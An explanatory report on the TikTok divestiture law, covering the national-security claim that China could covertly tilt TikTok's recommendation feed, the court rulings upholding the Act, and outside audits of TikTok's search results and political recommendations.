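# Foreign state influence through recommendation algorithms: the TikTok case

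## How TikTok's feed could be steered, and what the 2024 law required

TikTok is a short-video social media app with about 170 million monthly users in the United States and more than a billion worldwide, according to the federal appeals court ruling *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (D.C. Circuit, 2024). Its parent company, ByteDance, has significant operations in China and developed the software that chooses which videos each user sees. On April 24, 2024, President Biden signed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or lose the services that keep the app running there. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and a majority American-owned joint venture took over the US service a year later.

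The US government gave two reasons for the Act. One was the amount of personal data TikTok collects on Americans. The other, which is the subject here, was that the Chinese government might use ByteDance to secretly promote or suppress videos, which officials called covert content manipulation. This concern is about TikTok's recommender system, the software that predicts what each user will watch or like and then chooses and orders what they see.

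### How the For You feed ranks videos

TikTok opens on the For You feed, a stream of videos that differs for every user. On older social networks, people mostly saw posts made or shared by accounts they followed. TikTok relies far more on prediction. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan calls the For You feed "famously algorithmic" in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). According to TikTok's own explanation of the feed, an account's follower count is not a direct factor in the ranking.

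Adam Presser, TikTok's head of operations and trust and safety, described how the platform selects videos for users' feeds in a sworn declaration, now in the joint appendix at the Supreme Court (2024). Automated moderation checks every uploaded video and can remove it or send it to a human moderator. Some videos, such as footage of adults drinking to excess, break no rule but are still ineligible for the feed. From the eligible videos, the software picks a pool of candidates for a given user, scores each one and ranks them. Narayanan explains that platforms score only a small pool, typically a few hundred posts, because scoring everything would be too slow.

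The scores depend mainly on how long the user watches and what they like, share, comment on and follow. Captions, sounds and hashtags also count, as do device and account settings such as language and country, though TikTok gives these settings less weight. Finishing a long video is a strong signal of interest, while living in the same country as its creator is a weak one. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on the app builds up a record of reactions to more than half a million videos in four years.

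In December 2021 the New York Times columnist Ben Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, described a leaked document that explained the system to TikTok employees. Gizmodo reprinted its scoring formula, which in slightly tidier notation is:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The Times did not define the letters. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, an explainer from DeepLearning.AI, offers a plausible reading: P is the predicted chance that this user will take the action, E is the expected viewing time, and V is the value the company places on each action. The document itself calls the equation "highly simplified", so the real system has more terms.

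Julian McAuley, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego who reviewed the document, called the algorithm's design "traditional stuff" in a comment that appears in FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021). He attributed TikTok's edge to huge amounts of data and highly engaged users. Any company with a ranked feed could therefore tilt it in the way described below. In the government's argument, TikTok differs from those companies in who owns it.

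### A small change that no viewer could see

The following example and its numbers are invented. Suppose the software is deciding whether to show a user a video about a political protest.

| Action | Prediction for this user | Value set by the company | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.10 chance | 10 | 1.0 |
| Comment | 0.01 chance | 20 | 0.2 |
| Viewing time | 20 seconds | 0.3 per second | 6.0 |
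| Play at all | 0.80 chance | 1 | 0.8 |
| Total | | | 8.0 |

Suppose also that the user has time for a limited number of videos, and that a video needs a score of at least 7.0 to be among them. The protest video, at 8.0, qualifies. If someone at the company then adds a rule that multiplies the score of every video on this topic by 0.8, the protest video drops to 6.4 and another video replaces it. The feed still looks normal, and the user is not notified of the change.

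The rule would reduce the number of protest videos users see without removing them all. Any protest video that scored above 8.75 before the change would still clear the 7.0 threshold afterwards, so a suspicious user would still find some. A multiplier of 1.2 would instead lift videos with scores as low as about 5.8 over the threshold.

Creators would also struggle to tell whether TikTok had demoted their videos. According to research that Narayanan cites, an account's most popular video gets, on average, 64 times as many views as its median one, so a video with few views is no cause for suspicion. Narayanan also simulated demotion on a network where users reshare posts. Cutting the chance that a user saw a post by 10 percent barely affected its reach, while a 20 percent cut reduced its reach tenfold. TikTok's feed does not spread videos that way, and Narayanan attaches no importance to the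 exact figures, but the simulation shows that a small demotion can have a disproportionately large effect.

TikTok already adjusts the feed through automatic rules and by hand, for commercial and safety reasons. Staff can promote, or "heat", a chosen video; Presser gives Super Bowl highlights as an example. He says promotion accounts for less than 1 percent of US video views. A reviewer in the United States checks each video that staff promote there. The software also spaces out videos on topics such as dieting, exercise and mental health, because a long run of them could do harm. This is a form of demotion by topic, so a covert version would probably need a different list of topics but little new software. It would leave records inside the company, since Presser says updates to the recommendation engine are auditable, but users have no access to those records.

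### The four claims in the national-security argument

The government's case joins these mechanics to ByteDance's position in China. It comes down to four claims:

1. The Chinese government can compel ByteDance to act.
2. ByteDance can steer the US feed.
3. Outsiders would not notice.
4. The steering would change Americans' opinions.

The argument depends on all four premises. If ByteDance could refuse an order, or had no means of carrying it out, its ownership of TikTok would matter much less. If users could see that the feed was being steered, they could discount it or leave. If the steering changed nobody's mind, it would be a poor tool of foreign policy.

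Congress relied largely on Chinese law to argue that the Chinese government could compel companies to help it. *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2024), the House Energy and Commerce Committee's report on the bill, cites a 2017 statute that requires any organization to assist state intelligence work, and to keep that help secret if the government asks. The Chinese laws the committee lists concern intelligence, investigations and data. As the committee describes them, none deals with how a company ranks videos abroad, so applying them to the feed requires reading them broadly.

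Officials also pointed to less formal pressure. In a declaration to the courts, included in the second volume of the Supreme Court appendix (2024), Casey Blackburn, an assistant director of national intelligence, noted that ByteDance has an internal Communist Party committee. As of 2022, the company's chief editor headed the committee and at least 138 employees belonged to it. In the same volume, Kevin Vorndran of the FBI described how a Chinese regulator reprimanded ByteDance in April 2018 over vulgar content on two of its other apps. ByteDance shut one of them down, its founder apologized publicly, and the company committed to hiring 4,000 more people to monitor and censor content. This is good evidence that ByteDance yields to Beijing within China, but weaker evidence about what it would do to a feed in the United States.

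Blackburn wrote that the algorithm resides in China and that ByteDance largely maintains it. By this account, ByteDance could alter the feed itself or make its US subsidiary do so. According to the D.C. Circuit, TikTok replied that the US version runs on servers owned by the American company Oracle. TikTok said that Oracle and a separate TikTok subsidiary review code changes, and that the subsidiary approves any decision to promote or demote content in the United States. Both sides accept that ByteDance engineers wrote the original code, but they disagree about whether American reviewers could be relied on to stop a harmful change to it.

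Vorndran wrote that steering would take place "with little, if any, outward sign of PRC [People's Republic of China] control". The FBI finds it hard to tell whether a video appears for ordinary commercial reasons or because of a covert instruction. In the invented example, a score of 6.4 looks the same to anyone watching a single feed, whatever produced it. Researchers who compare many feeds are better placed to detect steering, but only audits can show how much better.

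Of the four claims, the one about opinions had the weakest support in these declarations. Blackburn wrote that China is stepping up its efforts to "mold U.S. public discourse" and to widen social divisions. This describes an aim, and surveys and experiments would be needed to test whether a tilted feed would achieve it.

### Fake accounts and open propaganda

Foreign actors can also try to game a feed with fake accounts, regardless of who owns the platform. In 2023 the United States indicted dozens of Chinese officials over a campaign that, according to Blackburn, used thousands of fake social media accounts to spread propaganda and harass dissidents. People who run such accounts have to win attention under the platform's rules, and the platform can find and remove the accounts. Presser told the courts that TikTok bans such networks and publishes reports on those it takes down.

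In open propaganda, a state broadcaster posts under its own name, and viewers can judge the message by its source. Selling TikTok would not stop open propaganda or fake accounts, since both also work on American-owned platforms. For the same reason, finding Chinese state media or fake accounts on TikTok does not show that ByteDance has interfered with the ranking.

### The 2020 orders and the path to the Act

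On August 6, 2020, President Trump, acting without Congress, issued an executive order that used emergency economic powers to prohibit certain transactions with ByteDance. Two federal courts blocked the prohibitions before they took effect, on the ground that they went beyond what the emergency powers law allows, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). Days after the first order, Trump ordered ByteDance to divest the assets behind TikTok's US operation. ByteDance challenged that order too, and in February 2021 the D.C. Circuit put the case on hold so that the new Biden administration could review the matter and negotiate.

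In talks that ran through 2021 and 2022, TikTok offered a security agreement under which ByteDance would remain the owner, data would be stored in the US, Oracle would review the code, and the government could shut the app down in some circumstances. Officials rejected it. By then the executive branch had neither a deal nor a ban in place, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee gave this as a reason for Congress to provide the legal authority itself.

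The House passed a first version of the bill on March 13, 2024, by 352 votes to 65. Its sponsors had introduced it eight days earlier (Miller, 2024, *US House of Representatives Overwhelmingly Passes Bill Aimed at TikTok*). The final text extended the time allowed for a sale from 180 days to 270. It was part of a larger spending package, which the House passed on April 20 and the Senate on April 23, according to the timeline in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *TikTok on the Clock* (2024). The Senate vote was 79 to 18, but senators were voting on the whole package, so the count is weak evidence of their views on TikTok.

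### What the Act prohibits, and what counts as a sale

The Act bars app stores from distributing or updating a "foreign adversary controlled application" for users in the United States, and it bars internet hosting companies from providing the services that keep one running. An app of TikTok's size could not last long without updates and servers. The Attorney General can sue violators for substantial civil penalties. The Act does not regulate what TikTok shows or penalize people for using the app.

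The Act names ByteDance and TikTok directly, so the government did not have to prove foreign control before the law applied to them. The President can designate other companies' apps through a separate process. The 270-day period for a sale ended on January 19, 2025. The President could grant one extension of up to 90 days after certifying to Congress that a sale was making progress, and a qualifying sale after the deadline would lift the prohibitions. TikTok argued that it could not complete a sale in 270 days, which made the law a ban in practice. The Supreme Court noted that the government did not contest the point.

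The definition of control matters most for judging a new owner. The foreign adversaries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Under the text that the D.C. Circuit quotes, a company is under a foreign adversary's control if it meets any one of these conditions:

- it has its domicile, headquarters or principal place of business in one of those countries, or exists under that country's laws;
- foreign persons of that description own at least 20 percent of it, directly or indirectly;
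- it is subject to the direction or control of such a person or entity.

The 20 percent threshold applies to combined holdings. If ByteDance kept 15 percent of a new company and another investor based in China bought 6 percent, their combined 21 percent would put the company over the threshold. A company under the threshold could still meet the last condition if a small shareholder had the power to direct its business.

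A sale ends the prohibitions only if the President determines, through an interagency process, that it is a "qualified divestiture". The sale must leave the app free of foreign adversary control, as the Act defines it, and rule out any "operational relationship" between the US business and former affiliates that a foreign adversary still controls. Under the Act, this includes any cooperation on running a content recommendation algorithm and any agreement to share data.

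Without the ban on cooperation, American investors could own all of TikTok's US business and still depend on engineers in China to update the ranking code. Someone under Chinese jurisdiction could then still add the 0.8 multiplier. The ban also made a sale much harder, because Chinese law forbids the export of TikTok's source code without government permission, and Blackburn thought permission unlikely. A buyer would therefore have to get Beijing's consent to take over the existing recommender or build a new one without ByteDance's help.

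## What the government told the courts, and what the courts accepted

TikTok, ByteDance and several users challenged the Act in 2024. Under the Act, such challenges go straight to the D.C. Circuit, which decided the case on written evidence, without a trial. The government's case rested on three declarations, now in the second volume of the Supreme Court appendix. Casey Blackburn wrote one for the intelligence agencies, and Kevin Vorndran wrote one for the FBI. David Newman, the second-ranking official in the Justice Department's National Security Division, wrote the third. He had taken part in the talks with TikTok. All three declarations contained classified passages that TikTok's lawyers could not read.

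### A prediction without a known American case

Early in his declaration, Blackburn conceded that the intelligence agencies had "no information" that China had covertly manipulated TikTok's U.S. platform, though they saw a risk that it might. Officials therefore had to base their case on Chinese law and ByteDance's conduct elsewhere.

Newman described the law in more detail than the House committee had. He listed five Chinese statutes, on national security, cybersecurity, terrorism, intelligence and espionage, each with a provision that bars companies from revealing a government request for help. The 2015 National Security Law includes control of the "ideological field" among the state's security tasks, and the 2017 intelligence law covers work abroad as well as at home. Those two provisions are more relevant to a video feed than anything in the committee's summary, though Newman cited no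 provision that mentions ranking. Vorndran thought China controls parent companies more often through informal business culture than through formal law. If he is right, it matters less whether ByteDance could lawfully refuse an order.

In the strongest claim, Blackburn cited intelligence reporting that ByteDance and TikTok's entities outside the United States had censored content outside China in response to Chinese demands. He concluded that the companies "would try to comply" if Beijing asked for the same in the United States.

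The government blacked out the examples that support this claim, along with most of the surrounding pages. The public version does not show which countries, topics or dates were involved, or whether the companies deleted posts or ranked them lower. Deletion is much easier for users to notice than a lower ranking. For public evidence, Blackburn cited an outside audit that compared hashtags on TikTok and Instagram.

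Newman also described voluntary interviews with people who knew TikTok's operations. They said an internal tool could suppress content when a user wrote certain words. Some of its rules applied only to users in China, but others may have applied elsewhere. Around 2022, TikTok was investigating whether anyone had ever used such rules in the United States. Newman did not report the result publicly. This is the closest the public declarations come to evidence about the US feed, but it shows only that the company may have been able to suppress content there.

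### TikTok's replies

TikTok called the manipulation claim speculative and said officials were wrong to say the recommender was in China, since the US version was now in Oracle's cloud. The D.C. Circuit agreed about the location but gave it little weight, because TikTok's own witnesses had said that ByteDance would "remain completely in control" of developing the source code, including the recommender's. Storing the software in the United States therefore did not remove the need to catch harmful updates.

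Steven Weber, a Berkeley professor whom TikTok hired as an expert, argued that the whole industry faces these risks and that TikTok's safeguards were at least as good as the norm. The court replied that TikTok had not named a comparable platform with equivalent ties to China.

### The security agreement that officials rejected

TikTok's main alternative to a sale was the proposed security agreement, which it submitted in final form on August 23, 2022. ByteDance would have remained the owner and continued to write the code. A new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, would have run the US platform under three directors with no ties to ByteDance, each subject to government approval. Outside firms paid by the companies would have audited the arrangement, including Oracle's code review. On March 6, 2023, officials told the company that the agreement was not enough and that they saw a sale as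 the only workable solution.

TikTok relied on Christopher Simkins to defend the agreement. Simkins had previously represented the Justice Department on the federal committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. He assumed that the threat was high and considered only whether the agreement would contain it.

| Safeguard | Newman's objection | Simkins's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by Oracle | The code ran to 2 billion lines and kept changing. Oracle estimated three years for a full review. | Oracle would commit to a first review within 180 days, using automated scans, and would then compare each update with code it had already checked. |
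| Checks on manual promotion | Staff could use this ordinary commercial feature to boost videos of Beijing's choosing. | The subsidiary would approve each promotion campaign, and Oracle and an outside monitor would check it against written policies. |
| Independent subsidiary | Its staff would not resist Chinese demands. | The government had used similar boards in hundreds of agreements, and Oracle would be a further check. |
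| Limits on data leaving the country | Exceptions would let user data reach China, and monitors could not tell proper transfers from improper ones. | The exceptions were narrow and needed government consent. Oracle could block unexpected traffic. |
| Shutdown option | It covered only listed violations, and the government would have to learn of a threat in time. | It covered unreviewed code and breaches of data controls, and would take effect within three days. |

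Simkins had good answers on the size of the code. He said the 2 billion lines included everything on TikTok's servers, while the iPhone app had 18.6 million. He also cited a press report that Google's code had reached 2 billion lines almost a decade earlier. He said a review on that scale would be difficult, but that he had set up reviews of systems at least as large.

Newman's objection about commercial features is harder to answer. He argued that staff could misuse the promotion tool even if Oracle could verify every line of code. Code review can show that the tool works as designed, but not why an employee picked a particular video. Simkins proposed to audit those choices as well. How much that would achieve depends on the written policy, because a rule that lets staff promote anything newsworthy would also let them promote a great deal that suits Beijing.

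Newman gave the example of a foreign adversary invading an American ally. Videos critical of the alliance might spread because Americans liked them, because TikTok's curators found them newsworthy, or because China had ordered it. The feed would look the same in each case. This difficulty is a fair criticism of any agreement that depends on monitoring, but it also means officials would struggle to prove manipulation if it happened.

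A lack of trust lay behind the technical dispute. Newman cited reports in Forbes that ByteDance employees had used IP addresses to track journalists, and that the company fired four internal auditors over it in 2022. He also cited recordings suggesting that ByteDance still had considerable control over the new subsidiary. Simkins replied that nobody had signed the agreement, so its protections were not fully in place. The tracking is good evidence that ByteDance staff abused their access to data, but weaker evidence that they would have got past Oracle's controls.

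### The D.C. Circuit accepted the manipulation argument

The D.C. Circuit upheld the Act on December 6, 2024, but rejected the government's argument that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, did not apply to a law about ownership. The court reasoned that choosing and arranging videos is a form of speech, as the Supreme Court had recognized for other platforms earlier that year in *Moody v. NetChoice*, and that the Act singled TikTok out.

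The judges then considered which level of scrutiny to apply. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, meaning that no less restrictive option would work almost as well. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and a law that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny generally applies when a law targets content. The Act's text does not mention content, but the government's argument about manipulation concerned content, and its brief named Taiwan as a possible subject of Chinese influence. The court assumed that strict scrutiny applied without deciding whether it did.

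The D.C. Circuit held that preventing covert manipulation and protecting data were each compelling interests on their own. It acknowledged that the government had no specific intelligence of manipulation in the United States. But courts give great weight to officials' "informed judgment" in national security cases, a phrase from a 2010 Supreme Court decision, and the judges found the government's prediction of such manipulation reasonable. They did not ask for proof that a manipulated feed would change anyone's opinions, because they considered the power to distort public debate in secret harmful enough.

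The D.C. Circuit also found it striking that TikTok had never squarely denied manipulating content at China's direction. TikTok could not see the classified examples, but it could have issued a general denial without them. Its silence gives some support to the claim about censorship overseas and very little to any claim about the American feed.

The judges treated the dispute over the security agreement as one about how much risk to accept, which they left to Congress and the executive branch. They did not decide whether Newman or Simkins was right about the technology, and they did not find that the agreement would have failed. They wrote that the result would be the same even if they settled every factual dispute in TikTok's favor. The court also rejected disclosure rules and government counter-speech as substitutes for a sale, reasoning that neither can remedy manipulation that stays secret.

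Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan agreed with the outcome but would have applied intermediate scrutiny. He pointed to a long history of limits on foreign control of mass communication. Congress restricted radio licenses to US citizens and companies in 1912, and in 1927 it denied licenses to companies with a fifth of their stock under foreign ownership.

### The Supreme Court ruled on data alone

The Supreme Court heard the case on January 10, 2025, and ruled a week later, two days before the prohibitions took effect. No justice dissented. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and took up the data argument first.

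The Court treated the goal of keeping Americans' data from China as content-neutral, because it has nothing to do with what anyone says on TikTok, and so applied intermediate scrutiny. The data at issue included details about people who have never used TikTok, because if a user shares a phone's contact list, the app can read the names, photos, job titles and notes stored there. The government feared that China could use such information to track federal employees, blackmail people or spy on companies.

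TikTok did not dispute that the government had an important interest in preventing China from collecting American users' data through the app. It argued that China was unlikely to do so because China had better ways to get the information. The Supreme Court deferred to Congress's prediction about the risk. Since intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive option, the Court did not have to decide whether TikTok's proposed security agreement would have worked.

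TikTok also argued that the manipulation rationale tainted the whole law because that rationale was about content and Congress would not have passed the Act without it. The Supreme Court addressed only the second point, concluding that Congress would have passed the Act over data collection alone. It noted that the House committee's report deals overwhelmingly with that concern.

The whole law survived, but the Supreme Court neither endorsed nor rejected the manipulation argument. It declined to say whether that rationale was content neutral, and it never weighed the evidence for it. The Court affirmed the D.C. Circuit's judgment on narrower grounds than the D.C. Circuit had used, and stressed that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate analysis.

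The Supreme Court justified the Act's ban on cooperating over a recommendation algorithm as data protection, although the ban looks like a measure against manipulation. Its reason was that ByteDance trains the algorithm on user data and, according to the government, had refused to stop sending American data to China for that purpose. Simkins had sworn that under the proposed agreement the training would take place in Oracle's US cloud. The Court relied on the government's account and did not discuss the conflict. In the lower court, as Srinivasan noted, the government had not argued that the Act could be upheld on data protection grounds alone.

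Both courts said they relied only on the public record, so neither gave the blacked-out examples of overseas censorship as a reason for its ruling. The D.C. Circuit did, however, rely on Blackburn's one-sentence public summary of those examples.

### Is covert manipulation just editing?

Two justices wrote separately. Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have held outright that the First Amendment applied because, in her view, TikTok expresses itself by selecting videos and creators have a right to associate with the publisher they prefer. She otherwise joined the Court's opinion.

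Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed only with the result, and complained that the Supreme Court had only two weeks to reach it. He welcomed the decision not to consider secret evidence, which TikTok had no chance to rebut, and he doubted that the law was content neutral. He accepted the government's argument about data but not its argument about manipulation. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion'", he wrote. Editors often do not explain why they ran one story and dropped another, and in his view Americans are free to make such choices together with a foreign adversary.

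The D.C. Circuit had already answered this kind of objection by reasoning that the Act targets control and leaves content alone. After a sale, the new owners could show the same mix of videos, and the Chinese government could still post its own. Srinivasan added that China might want to promote anti-China videos, for instance to create a pretext for action against the United States. Congress would object to that too, so its concern could not simply be a dislike of pro-China views.

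This answer is strong if the editor is a ByteDance engineer in Beijing acting on government orders, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Secrecy also matters, because TikTok's users would not know that a government had taken over the editing, whereas a newspaper's readers generally know who edits it, even if they do not know the reasons for each choice.

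The answer is less convincing for TikTok's American company and its users, who have such rights. The Act would bar cooperation with ByteDance on the algorithm even if ByteDance published every ranking rule. Officials also worry about control because of what it would let China show people, and the D.C. Circuit acknowledged that this justification refers to content. "Control, not content" accurately describes the Act's text, but the reasons behind the Act involve both.

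Users also objected. Hannah Cox, who makes videos for a group called BASED Politics, told the court that she knew of no other way to reach the same young audience. The users relied on *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask in writing for mail that officials had labeled communist propaganda. Srinivasan thought that case was different because the Act, unlike the postal law, does not make people identify themselves to the government to receive foreign views and does not single out a viewpoint. He also reasoned that critics can answer labeled propaganda in a way they cannot answer hidden manipulation.

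### What legislators said about the videos

TikTok also cited remarks by members of Congress as evidence that they disliked what the app showed. The D.C. Circuit called these "stray comments" and acknowledged that they suggested some members were hostile to certain content. It refused to strike down the law on that basis, because courts do not overturn an otherwise valid statute over the alleged motives of those who voted for it. The court said the best evidence of the Act's purpose was the Act itself, which lets TikTok continue under a new owner regardless of what content it shows.

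TikTok then pointed out that the rules for designating other companies' apps exempt those used mainly for product, business or travel reviews. It argued that the size of this loophole showed the law was really aimed at TikTok's content. The court saw the exemption as a good-faith attempt to focus on the greatest risks.

These replies settle the legal question, but they don't explain why members voted as they did. The two possible motives are hard to separate, because a legislator who sees a run of unwelcome videos may take them as a sign of Chinese interference when they could equally reflect what young Americans like to watch. The remarks cannot show which explanation is right, and neither court had to decide.

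## What audits, surveys and experiments have found

Since US officials knew of no covert manipulation of the American feed, most of the public evidence comes from outside researchers. Some count what users post, while others create accounts and record what the app shows those accounts. None can see the ranking code or the company's internal records, so at best they can find a pattern that manipulation would explain.

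### Hashtags on TikTok and Instagram

The outside audit that Blackburn cited was the Network Contagion Research Institute's *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023). The institute, a research group that works with Rutgers University, compared how often 60 hashtags appeared on TikTok and Instagram. It borrowed the method from TikTok, which had used similar counts a month earlier to defend itself against accusations of anti-Israel bias.

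Instagram had more users, so the researchers expected 1.5 to 2 Instagram posts for every TikTok post. The ratio was roughly 2 to 1 for hashtags about pop culture and US politics, but 11.1 to 1 for hashtags about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority that China has detained in large numbers. It was 15.3 to 1 for Taiwan and 37.7 to 1 for Tibet.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that these totals covered each platform's entire history. Instagram launched in 2010 and TikTok reached international users in 2017, so Instagram had seven more years to accumulate posts. American interest in Tibet spiked in 2008 and 2016, according to Google data, before TikTok was available internationally. Cato overlooked that Instagram did not exist in 2008 either. TikTok's users are also younger and may never have followed the Tibetan protests of 2008.

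Cato's objections could account for much of the Tibet ratio, but the platforms' ages do not explain the Ukraine result. Instagram had 8.5 times as many posts with Ukraine-related hashtags as TikTok, even though both platforms were well established when Russia began its full-scale invasion in 2022. Differences between their users might still explain the gap.

The data may be unreliable, because a single hashtag supporting Kashmir had more than 225 million posts on TikTok, about ten times the total for all the US political hashtags in the sample. The researchers doubted that this could happen without TikTok's knowledge, but a counting error could also explain the number.

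Even accurate hashtag totals would be weak evidence about ranking, because they measure what people upload. TikTok could demote every video about Tibet without changing the hashtag count, at least until creators gave up posting them.

### What TikTok showed people who searched

In *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs* (2025), Finkelstein, Yanovsky and colleagues examined what the app displays. The team came from Rutgers and the same institute, so the study was not an independent check on the hashtag report. In July 2024 they created 24 new accounts on each of TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, posing as 16-year-olds in the United States. Each account searched for one of four terms, and the researchers tried to collect the first 300 videos per term on each platform. Analysts classified each video as critical of the Chinese Communist Party, favorable to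 it, neutral or irrelevant.

| Search term | Critical: TikTok | Critical: Instagram | Critical: YouTube | Irrelevant: TikTok | Irrelevant: Instagram | Irrelevant: YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiananmen | 19.6% | 56.7% | 64.7% | 45.6% | 7.7% | 3.3% |
| Tibet | 5.0% | 31.7% | 12.0% | 30.9% | 4.7% | 33.0% |
| Uyghur | 10.7% | 84.0% | 19.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Xinjiang | 2.3% | 17.3% | 21.7% | 69.3% | 6.7% | 2.0% |

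TikTok returned the smallest share of critical videos for every search term, but it did not consistently return a larger share of favorable ones. For Xinjiang, the region where most Uyghurs in China live, favorable videos made up 24 percent of TikTok's results, compared with 49 percent on Instagram and 53 percent on YouTube. If someone was manipulating the results, they were suppressing criticism more than promoting propaganda.

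Much of the gap comes from the irrelevant videos. Without them, TikTok still has the lowest critical share for three of the four terms, but its share for "Uyghur" rises to 27 percent, above YouTube's 20 percent. The researchers suggest that irrelevant videos may be a way to distract users. A search engine could also show such videos when it runs short of matches, and TikTok's search for "Tiananmen" stopped after 158 videos.

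The researchers then checked whether popularity could explain the results. On TikTok, critical videos averaged 113,767 likes and favorable ones 28,152, yet the searches returned 84 critical videos and 250 favorable ones. Users seemed to prefer the critical videos, which TikTok showed less often. Instagram and YouTube also returned more favorable videos than likes alone would predict, but the mismatch on TikTok was about three times as large as on Instagram and nearly five times as large as on YouTube.

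Finkelstein and colleagues concluded that TikTok probably suppresses criticism of the Chinese government. Likes are hard to use as a test of this, because a video collects them only after the platform has shown it to people. A few viral videos can also raise an average. If critical videos in these results averaged more than 100,000 likes, at least some had reached very large audiences, which is hard to reconcile with a blanket policy of hiding such videos.

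The audit also covered only search results. The government was mainly concerned about the feed, which selects subjects for users, whereas a teenager who searches for "Tibet" has already chosen one. TikTok could rank search results and feed videos differently. The new accounts used in the audit also lacked the viewing history that shapes an ordinary user's feed.

### How wording and coding change the result

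The analysts' rules were debatable. A scenic picture of Tiananmen Square counted as favorable to the party if it did not mention the 1989 massacre, and so did videos of Uyghur food and dance. News coverage of the massacre's anniversaries counted as neutral. Some other choices would have made TikTok look worse. Counting all the neutral Tiananmen videos as critical, for example, would have widened its gap with YouTube.

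Reported disagreement between the analysts also fell, from 13.5 percent of TikTok's Tibet videos in the Network Contagion Research Institute's preliminary report of August 2024 to about 1 percent in the 2025 paper. The two versions used partly different data, which may explain some of the change.

In *Algorithm Manipulation*, the Polish team of Krzyśpiak, Kowieski and Mazek (2026) adapted the American method and recorded about 9,600 TikTok search results in Poland between July and October 2025. When they searched for the Polish phrase for "Tiananmen Square massacre", 77 percent of the videos criticized the Chinese government. When they searched for Xinjiang, 1 percent did, and travel videos dominated. These results suggest that the search term matters a great deal, since a person who types "massacre" is asking for a different kind of video from someone who types the name of a place.

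The search for re-education camps gives stronger grounds for suspicion, because 89 percent of its results were unrelated to the subject. But Krzyśpiak and colleagues did not run the same searches on another platform, so they could not tell whether TikTok was unusual. They also suggested that TikTok might leave Tiananmen videos alone to look impartial. By that reasoning, the results would count as a sign of manipulation whether or not they included criticism.

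### The survey of American users

In the third part of their paper, Finkelstein and colleagues surveyed 1,214 American adults about their social media use and their views of China. People who spent more time on TikTok rated China's human rights record more favorably. The correlation was 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For Instagram it was 0.28, and the difference was not statistically significant.

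TikTok users tend to be younger, and younger people rated China more favorably, so the researchers adjusted for age, gender, ethnicity, party and use of other platforms. After that adjustment, each step up the scale of TikTok use was associated with a rating of China 0.18 points higher on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.15 points for Facebook. Facebook has no Chinese owner, so its similar result suggests that something other than ByteDance's control can produce such a pattern.

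TikTok use also predicted agreement that China is one of the world's most desirable travel destinations, and no other platform had a significant effect on this view after the same adjustments. But a single survey cannot show whether TikTok use or the favorable view of China came first. People who already like China may enjoy TikTok more, or some unmeasured trait may lead to both, as the researchers acknowledged in 2025. In 2024, the Network Contagion Research Institute had described the same kind of data as a sign of "successful indoctrination", a conclusion that the survey could not support. TikTok forcefully denied the report's claims, according to KQED's *TikTok Stacking Algorithms in Chinese Government's Favor, Study Claims*.

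### A Republican skew in 2024

Other researchers have tested the For You feed, though on American politics. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) used automated accounts that appeared to be in New York, Texas and Georgia. Over 27 weeks before the election, most accounts first watched up to 400 videos favoring one party and then recorded what the feed recommended. The analysis covered 323 runs and about 284,000 recommendations. Language models classified the politics of the recommended videos that had English transcripts, about a quarter of the total.

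Republican accounts received about 11.8 percent more videos matching their politics than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts saw about 7.5 percent more videos from the opposing side. Videos attacking the other party accounted for most of the difference. Likes, views, shares, comments and follower counts could not explain the difference.

TikTok may have had a motive to skew its recommendations deliberately, since Donald Trump had come out against banning it by the time of the election, but simply trying to hold users' attention could produce the same skew. TikTok's scoring formula gives weight to expected viewing time, which outsiders cannot see. If Democrats stopped to watch videos attacking their own party and Republicans scrolled past the equivalent, the algorithm would serve more of them to Democrats. Ibrahim and colleagues calculated that, to explain the skew, a hidden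 signal of this kind would have to differ between the parties' videos by 98 times as much as likes do. That seems implausible, though less so if the gap in likes was very small.

In a later audit, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), Pecher, Tuna and colleagues found that feeds about US politics drifted the other way, toward left-leaning videos. They ran most of their accounts in September 2025 and suggested that events in the country might explain the drift. In both periods the feed leaned against the party that held the White House, possibly because attacks on whoever is in power hold people's attention. ByteDance owned TikTok during both the 2024 audit and the September 2025 runs, so its ownership alone cannot explain the change in direction.

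### Audits that are hard to repeat

The two audits also used different methods, and small differences in method can change the results. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) spent about nine person-months trying to repeat earlier work on what personalizes the feed. One earlier team's published code lacked essential parts, and another's had disappeared. The earlier researchers had found that following a creator had the strongest effect, but the new team found that watching a video did. The new team's results also changed with the measure of similarity they chose.

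When the researchers requested the accounts' data from TikTok, most of the likes and follows were missing, so the recommender may never have used them. TikTok also banned five accounts during the audit and 15 afterwards.

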